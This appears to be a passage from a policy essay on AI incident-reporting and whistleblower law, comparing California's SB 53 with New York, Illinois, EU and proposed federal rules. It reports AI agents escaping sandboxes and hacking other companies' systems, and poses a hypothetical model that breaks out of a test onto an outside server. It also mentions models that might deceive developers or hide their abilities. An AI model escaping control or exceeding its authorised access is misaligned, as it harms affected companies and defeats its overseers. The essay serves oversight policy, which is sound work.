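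The outside investigation answered some of these questions, but on OpenAI's terms. The company gave the researchers access to only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public learned a good deal about the agents but much less about their managers. After an air crash, by contrast, the NTSB can examine an airline's conduct without the airline's approval of its questions.

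Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Supporters say it would also have given California about two more years to develop its rules. These claims could be right, but Wiener was defending his own bill while running for Congress, and no one can test what companies would have done under a law that never took effect. An annual audit might easily have missed a flaw that agents discovered during one test.

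### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It had also fought SB 1047.

In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asks California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to keep models from getting around internal controls.

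This wording closely fits the Hugging Face attack, and because it covers conduct that "could" cause a breach, it might also apply to a near miss. But it mainly requires monitoring, which would help a company notice an escape sooner. The state would learn of the escape only if lawmakers also widened the duty to report. The wording also might not cover a model that escaped and copied itself without touching another company's data.

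Newsom's spokesperson answered critics by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The act provides for an annual review, but it directs the reviewers only to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Lawmakers would have to amend the act to change what counts as a critical safety incident.

### The incidents that nobody had to report

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several such incidents in 2026. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for it, the company disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta also disclosed incidents in which agents acted without authorisation.

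Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. The companies announced them voluntarily, and a company that does so attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. This weakens the economists' argument that silence suggests a company has something to hide. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that reports no escapes has had none, failed to notice them or chosen not to disclose them.

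In early September, Reuters connected OpenAI to a hijacking of a German website by autonomous agents, which had not been public before. The hijacking had happened about four months earlier, in May. If journalists can trace such an attack to its source, the evidence exists outside the company, but tracing takes time, and other developers can't learn from the attack in the meantime.

Other American laws fill little of the gap. CNA's September explainer found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by AI models. The SEC's four-day reporting rule applies only to public companies, and only to attacks that matter to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal information leaks, so an agent that steals medical records could trigger a report, but one that steals test answers probably would not.

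### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the act took effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the act with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model the company had just released. OpenAI disputed the accusation, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

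GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework requires safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards are necessary only when a high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

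The Midas Project questioned the tests as well as the interpretation. OpenAI has no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. An earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI may have intended its framework to be read this way. But a company that writes its own rule and explains what it meant after a release has an advantage, and the Midas Project had a fair point that OpenAI should have clarified the text first, which SB 53 would have allowed. The act excuses a misleading statement about safety if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework required.

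The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine against any developer under SB 53 is publicly known.

The accusation shows how outsiders can use published frameworks. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's promises with its safety report and identified a specific inconsistency, much as Galatis compared Millstone's practice with its safety analysis. Before 2026, breaking such a promise might have embarrassed the company, but California could not have fined it under this law. Outsiders can only make this comparison for steps that leave a trace in public documents. If a company falsely claimed to have applied a safeguard, an outsider would probably need an employee to point it out.

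### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Two other states have copied much of SB 53. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, compares the American laws with the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the act. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

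| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incident |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
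| Receiver | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Independent audit every year | Independent evaluators for many new models |

New York and Illinois would get reports sooner than California does, but about the same incidents, because all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. A repeat of the Hugging Face attack would therefore raise the same doubts in each state about whether it met the definition.

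Illinois's main addition is an annual audit. A large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the result. The auditor has to describe any significant departure from the act's requirements. That could help in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor with access to internal records would have to say whether the company had followed its framework. As METR points out, though, the audit checks procedure and not whether the models are safe. A company that followed a poor framework could still pass.

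European rules on incidents are broader. Under the Code of Practice, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must analyse the root cause and the chain of events, which is much closer to what a nuclear operator or an airline must provide.

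The cybersecurity breach category, which does not require injury, might have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The unreleased model could therefore fall outside the code's duties, even if they applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named. The AI Office also could not enforce these duties until 2 August, about two weeks after the attack became public.

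The EU also gets some information earlier. A developer must send the AI Office a safety report before it puts one of the most capable models on the European market, whereas California lets it publish one at release. The earlier deadline gives EU officials a chance to ask questions before the model is released there, if they have enough staff who can understand the answers.

### One national rule or a floor for the states

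In Washington, the dispute is over whether a federal law should replace these state laws or add to them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years it would also preempt, or override, state laws on how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them.

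The sponsors then split up the draft and introduced its main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the hack. The bill's requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring, the Commerce Secretary could also order a company to suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the bill but thinks the government should be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

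According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office told Saxena (2026) that the plan would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal matters.

Supporters of a single federal rule want to avoid a patchwork of state requirements. Representative Erin Houchin, quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, said that fifty different laws could make the United States fall behind China. Having several regimes does impose a burden on developers, though a modest one so far. From 2027, one incident could require reports to California within 15 days, to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, and to Brussels on a different schedule with different contents.

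A better argument for federal control is that the federal government is more able to assess the reports. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting, expect it to take the lead on threats to national security because states often lack the resources and expertise. A state emergency office can make only limited use of a report about an AI-designed weapon if it can't assess the threat. SB 53 lets Cal OES forward incident reports to the federal government, but the act doesn't mention forwarding the summaries of internal risk, which only staff with a specific need to know may see.

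Opponents doubt that Congress will act. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that state lawmakers had served as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener objected to a December 2025 order by President Trump that discouraged state AI laws. He called it absurd for the federal government to do nothing and also tell the states to do nothing. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic said it preferred a federal law in principle but supported California's because AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement.

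The choice depends a good deal on how strict the federal law is and how quickly Congress could correct it. After the Hugging Face attack, California could widen its definition of an incident in a single legislative session. If a federal law had blocked such changes for three years, only Congress could have closed the gap. But the states have not experimented much with the definition, since all three adopted the same flawed one. Illinois's audits are a better example of what states can contribute.

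SB 53 already contains a way to reduce duplication without overriding state law. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer can then comply with the state's incident-reporting duty by following the federal one. If the federal rule became weaker, Cal OES would have to withdraw the designation. That answers much of the complaint about duplicate reports, at least for California. (The same act bars California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic AI risk, so its authors evidently saw some merit in uniformity.)

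The FRONTIER Act has moved towards a federal minimum that states may exceed. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was revising the bill in November to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

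In September, Obernolte hoped the full House would vote on the bill in December. Unless it becomes law first, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends, two days after the reporting duties in New York and Illinois begin.

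## Do the two tools work better together, and how could they be combined for AI?

California, New York and Illinois all use the same narrow definition of a reportable AI incident, which limits both what companies must report and what most employees can report with legal protection. California's SB 53 protects only certain safety staff when they warn of a danger that breaks no law, but the state protects any employee who reports a violation. Each kind of incident that lawmakers add to the reporting duty would therefore let every employee report, with protection, a company's failure to disclose it. If the law covered any model that escapes its test environment, a server engineer who knew of an unreported escape could go to the attorney general, however small the damage.

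### How each tool strengthens the other

When a company misses a reporting deadline, an engineer can point to that fact instead of having to defend her judgment that a product is dangerous. Kim Gwang-ho's award for exposing Hyundai depended on such a failure. A reporting duty also helps an employee who would rather not go to a regulator. She can tell a hesitant manager that the law requires a report by a certain date, and if he files it, the regulator learns of the hazard but not her name.

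Insiders can reveal that a report is false or missing. At Cruise, about a hundred employees could have corrected the company's account of the crash.

SB 53 makes this check harder than necessary by exempting both companies' and employees' reports from California's public records law. There are good reasons for the exemption, but an engineer who helped shut down an escaped model can't notice that her company left the escape out of a report she hasn't seen. Giving the staff who handled an incident a copy of the company's report on it would fix much of this problem with few drawbacks.

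The support for combining the tools comes mostly from reasoning and individual cases. A proper test would compare similar companies under both tools, only one tool, and neither, and would measure harm without relying on anyone's reports.

### How they can get in each other's way

Both tools give companies a reason to put less in writing. If a written warning can start a legal deadline or reach a regulator, a cautious lawyer may advise engineers to raise concerns by telephone, much as General Motors trained its staff to avoid the word "defect". The whistleblower then has no documents, and the incident report contains fewer facts. Managers may also share bad test results with fewer people, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers but also fewer people who could solve the problem.

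SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it but does not define "discover", so Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define it. A company could decide that it discovers an incident only when a committee says so. An employee who saw the incident three weeks earlier would then have trouble showing that the report was late.

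A company can also report too much. If it can be fined for omitting a report but not for sending an unnecessary one, the safest policy is to send everything. Suppose a state office can read 400 reports a year carefully. Under a high reporting threshold, it receives 200 reports, including six of the year's ten serious warnings, and finds all six. Under a low threshold, it receives 4,000 reports, including all ten warnings. If the staff pick 400 at random, they can expect to find one. They could do much better by sorting the reports first, but that takes expertise and a reporting form with the right questions.

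### Rewarding companies that report themselves

In their 1994 article *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell examined a different way to get companies to report, by giving violators who confess a smaller fine than those who get caught. They concluded that this discount need not weaken deterrence, as long as the reduced fine is about equal to what a silent violator expects to pay.

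Suppose 100 of 500 factories have broken a safety rule. An agency inspects one factory in five and fines each violator it finds $1 million, so a violator's expected fine is $200,000. Now suppose the agency reduces the fine to $199,000 for any factory that reports itself before an inspection. Violators then pay slightly less on average by reporting than by staying silent, and breaking the rule is still about as expensive as before. If all 100 violators report, the agency has to inspect only one in five of the other 400 factories. It makes 80 visits instead of 100 and learns of all 100 violations instead of about 20.

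Kaplow and Shavell identified two advantages of self-reporting. The agency saves money because it doesn't have to catch those who report, and violators exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk. In a dangerous industry, a third advantage may be greater, which is that the agency learns of the hazard while someone can still remove it.

The scheme depends on the threat of inspection. If the agency stopped inspecting because so many reports were coming in, violators would risk little by staying silent and would stop reporting. The argument also applies only to violators who know what they have done, so the scheme gives a company no reason to look for a fault it has not found.

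### When silence is cheaper

SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to report an incident but not for the incident itself, so California has no fine for the incident that it could reduce. The fine for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), private parties cannot sue a developer for violating the act's disclosure rules.

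A company that cares only about money will report if

*C* < *p* × *F*

where *C* is the cost of reporting, *p* is the chance that silence leads to a penalty, and *F* is the penalty. The table sets *F* at the $1 million maximum and uses three invented costs. The lowest might cover a few days of lawyers' and engineers' time, and the highest might include a delayed product.

| Chance of exposure and penalty | Expected penalty | Reporting costs $50,000 | Reporting costs $300,000 | Reporting costs $1.2 million |
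|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| 10% | $100,000 | Reports | Silent | Silent |
| 40% | $400,000 | Reports | Reports | Silent |
| 90% | $900,000 | Reports | Reports | Silent |

If reporting costs $300,000, the company reports only when the chance of exposure is above 30 percent. If reporting costs $1.2 million, the company stays silent even when exposure is certain.

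Whistleblower protection raises *p*. Suppose outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering the incident, and 20 employees know about it. If each employee has a 3 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that somebody reveals it rises to 51 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.97²⁰). The expected penalty rises from $100,000 to about $510,000, so a company for which reporting costs $300,000 now reports. But employees do not decide independently, because they share managers and fears, and each may assume that someone else will speak up. If a hundred people at Cruise had each had an independent 3 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would have been about 95 percent, yet apparently nobody came forward.

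The formula leaves out reputation, which can push a company either way. Suppose reporting costs $300,000 and a company that stays silent has a 20 percent chance of being exposed. A $1 million fine alone would not persuade it to report, because the expected fine is only $200,000. Now suppose news of the incident would also cost the company $2 million in lost business however it came out, and getting caught hiding it would cost a further $20 million. Reporting then costs $2.3 million if the news gets out, while silence costs an average of $4.6 million (20 percent of $23 million), so the company reports. If customers hardly cared about the concealment and it cost only $2 million extra, silence would cost $1 million on average and the company would keep quiet.

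The formula also simplifies the law, since $1 million is the maximum fine and several missed reports could bring several fines. A lawsuit may also follow a disclosure. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. Other companies may conclude that admitting to an incident is expensive, though in this case Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI took responsibility.

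### Which companies and which events

SB 53's computing threshold is easy to apply and exempts most small companies, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the law would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American models. More efficient training could also produce dangerous models below the threshold.

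Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want independent incident reporting for AI agents and for open models, which anyone can download. They consider a June 2026 demonstration more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. In it, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Requiring the model's developer to report incidents would do little about this, because the developer may never learn what others do with its model. Reports would have to come from victims, security companies or the businesses that run the agents.

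Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are imperfect but necessary. They suggest that lawmakers first decide what a policy should achieve and then choose a measure that fits, which could be the number of people a model affects rather than the computing power used to train it. For example, a law meant to catch dangerous experiments inside a laboratory could use computing power, while a law meant to track harm to the public could count users.

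The main disagreement about which events to report is over near misses. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's approach because it bases rules on demonstrated risks and leaves companies room to experiment. A September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts events that could have caused harm as incidents.

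Reason's principle is a stronger argument for near-miss reports than against them. An escape that injures no one still shows that a safeguard failed, and a rule triggered only by deaths will be based on less evidence.

California has since moved towards the broader definition. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November the agencies and four outside experts recommended broadening incident reporting and shortening the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. These are only recommendations, and the legislature could take up new bills from 7 December.

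The new definition will matter more than the deadline, because if it still depends on a company's own judgment of deception and risk, the company can argue that a 48-hour deadline never started. A rule modelled on the nuclear industry's reports of weakened safeguards might instead cover any model that reaches a computer outside its authorised environment or whose developer finds that it has altered its own activity logs, and an engineer could apply either test in minutes.

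### Who should read the reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses whether a regulator or a body with no power to punish should run such a system. A regulator can order a repair, but people are more candid with a body that can't punish them, which is why American pilots send their reports to NASA. An AI law could require reports of serious events to a regulator and allow voluntary reports of smaller ones to a separate body.

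Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) supports a voluntary federal system covering serious risks and harms, including weapons, cyber threats and illegal discrimination. Such a system could reveal problems that no legislature had thought to list. But companies would be least likely to volunteer their most embarrassing incidents, so it would work better as a supplement to a legal duty to report than as a replacement for one.

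The Commerce Department's centre for assessing AI safety is the obvious federal body to receive reports, but it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that the government recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Employees might reasonably wonder who would see their names if they sent the centre a warning.

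Other AI companies also need to know about incidents, because their systems may have the same flaw. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but says that details of how companies use the agreement are unclear. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the agreement, says in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that it wants information about risks to reach the right people in time. Private sharing can spread a fix quickly, but it gives the public no way to judge whether the companies are careful.

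Computer security has a compromise called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program first tells the people who can fix it, and the public learns of it later. For AI, a government office could receive warnings about dangerous capabilities from developers and outside researchers, then pass the important ones to agencies and companies that can prepare defences. If a new model could break a common type of power-plant software, for example, the plants would have time to update the software before criminals heard of the weakness. For this to work, each field needs an agency with the staff and authority to act on the warnings.

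### Immunity for companies and awards for employees

GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, also proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they report in good faith.

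Such a deposit could give companies a stronger incentive to report than SB 53's fine does. If getting caught would cost a company a $5 million deposit as well as the $1 million penalty, a reporting cost of $300,000 would be worth paying whenever the chance of exposure was above 5 percent, compared with 30 percent under the fine alone.

Deciding how much immunity to give is harder. Full immunity would let a reckless company escape every penalty by filing a report, and if it covered lawsuits, a victim such as Hugging Face would have to bear its own losses. Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports reducing penalties enough to make reporting worthwhile, but not waiving them entirely. The FAA's waiver for pilots suggests some limits, since it excludes deliberate violations and requires a report within ten days. A law could also bar the state from using a company's report as evidence against that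 company, while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence.

Immunity for companies that report first can also undermine the awards that Beri and Baker recommend for AI whistleblowers. If the company pays no penalty, there is no penalty money to reward the employee who found the problem. She then has a reason to go to the state before her managers do. This may bring the information out faster, but it also discourages her from telling colleagues who could fix the problem right away.

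Copying the SEC's awards into SB 53 would achieve little. The SEC pays only in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and California's maximum for one violation is exactly $1 million, so a whistleblower who exposed a single missing report would get nothing. Even without that threshold, the award at the SEC's top rate of 30 percent would be at most $300,000, less than many engineers at leading AI companies earn in a year. California would have to raise its fines substantially or pay awards from a separate fund. For now, its experts have recommended extending SB 53's whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would be cheaper.

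### Independent checks

Outside evaluators can examine a company without waiting for an employee to speak up. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws, one on standards for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems and one creating a state registry of AI auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a problem with this approach: evaluators work under contract for the companies they evaluate.

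In finance, Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed a client's fraud often lost the client. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. California's experts recommend licensing evaluators and revoking the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. They also suggest that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies, which would remove much of the pressure because an evaluator could no longer lose its next contract over a harsh finding.

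Under the same recommendations, evaluators would give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would also set minimum safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These standards would address the weakness of Illinois's audits, which can approve a company for following its own poor framework.

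GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules didn't require an outside investigation or make OpenAI share the lessons with other developers. A duty to preserve data would also help whistleblowers, who could tell an investigator which logs to request instead of copying them and risking an accusation of theft.

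The Carnegie report from November 2026, which Ziosi wrote with a dozen others, calls for California to build its capacity to evaluate AI and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, another works at Cal OES, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. They disclosed these moves. The overlap probably reflects how few people know the subject well, but it also makes independence harder.

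The strictest option is to require approval in advance. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve any very large model before it is trained and again before it is released, as the FAA does with aircraft designs. This would replace much of SB 53's disclosure, but the regulator would still need insiders, because a company could use a model internally without permission and employees might be the only people who knew. *Certified Safe* therefore also recommends stronger whistleblower protection.

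### What 76 experts thought

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. The ranges below show the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would be effective |
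|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Outside checks of a company's own tests | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |

The experts also chose their preferred combinations of measures. Incident reporting, risk assessments and outside model audits each appeared in more than 40 percent of these combinations. Whistleblower protection was among the eight measures that did best overall, so the experts seem to favour using several tools together.

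Depending on the risk, 9 to 30 percent of respondents did not agree that incident reporting would be effective, and 25 to 34 percent did not agree that whistleblower protection would be. These shares may include people who were neutral or unsure. One reasonable ground for doubt is that the survey assumed the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would supervise it. In the case of GM's ignition switch, the law required manufacturers to report to NHTSA, but the agency failed to read what it received.

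The survey also measures opinion, not results. Only about 8 percent of the respondents worked in industry, where people would know most about the personal risks of reporting. Experts who think AI poses serious risks may have been more willing to answer.

### Trade secrets, dangerous details, false alarms and cost

Companies fear that reports will reveal their methods. A report can describe how a model escaped without explaining how the company trained it, and SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential. The concern is more justified with evaluators, who may see several competitors' systems. Licensing rules could require evaluators to assign separate staff to rival companies.

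Dangerous information is a more serious problem, because a detailed report on a model's ability to design a virus might help somebody make one. A report can give the test result and the safeguards that failed while leaving out the instructions. But the investigators who check it will sometimes need the full evidence, and a state office that stores many such files would attract spies. The evidence is probably safer on the company's premises, where investigators can inspect it.

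False alarms waste time, and a careless leak could damage a company that has done nothing wrong. These mistakes matter most when a report can lead directly to a drastic order. California's experts want the state to be able to halt a model if compelling evidence shows an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. The company could challenge the order in court only after it took effect. A mistaken order could cut off millions of users, so it makes sense to require strong evidence for a shutdown but very little for a report.

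A company with revenue of $500 million that filed 20 reports a year at $300,000 each would spend $6 million, or 1.2 percent of its revenue. A small developer would find $6 million much harder to afford. Reporting also takes up the time of safety engineers, who are often the people who should be repairing the fault. A two-stage system would help with both problems. The company would send a few lines within 48 hours, and would send a full analysis some weeks later only for events that the receiver considered important.

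### An escape under a combined system

Suppose an AI model finds a way onto the internet during a routine test and enters another company's server. An engineer sees the traffic and shuts the model down after 40 minutes. Nobody is hurt, and nothing is missing from the server.

Under SB 53 as it stands, the company probably doesn't have to tell the state, and the engineer probably has no protection if she tells the state herself. Under a law that combined the proposals above, reaching an outside computer would be enough to trigger a report. The company would file a short notice within 48 hours, keep its logs and warn the owner of the server. In return for reporting promptly, it would pay a smaller penalty for any rule it had broken.

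The engineer would get a copy of the notice. She reads that the company's monitoring system detected the escape, but she knows someone had switched the system off nine days earlier and that she saw the traffic by chance. She tells her manager, who refuses to correct the notice. Because the law requires accurate reports, she can take the matter to the attorney general with protection, even though safety is not part of her job. Investigators then ask for nine days of logs, and other developers receive a warning about the route the model used.

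In this case, both disclosure and whistleblowing depend on the engineer noticing the traffic. If she had missed it, neither she nor the company would have had anything to report.
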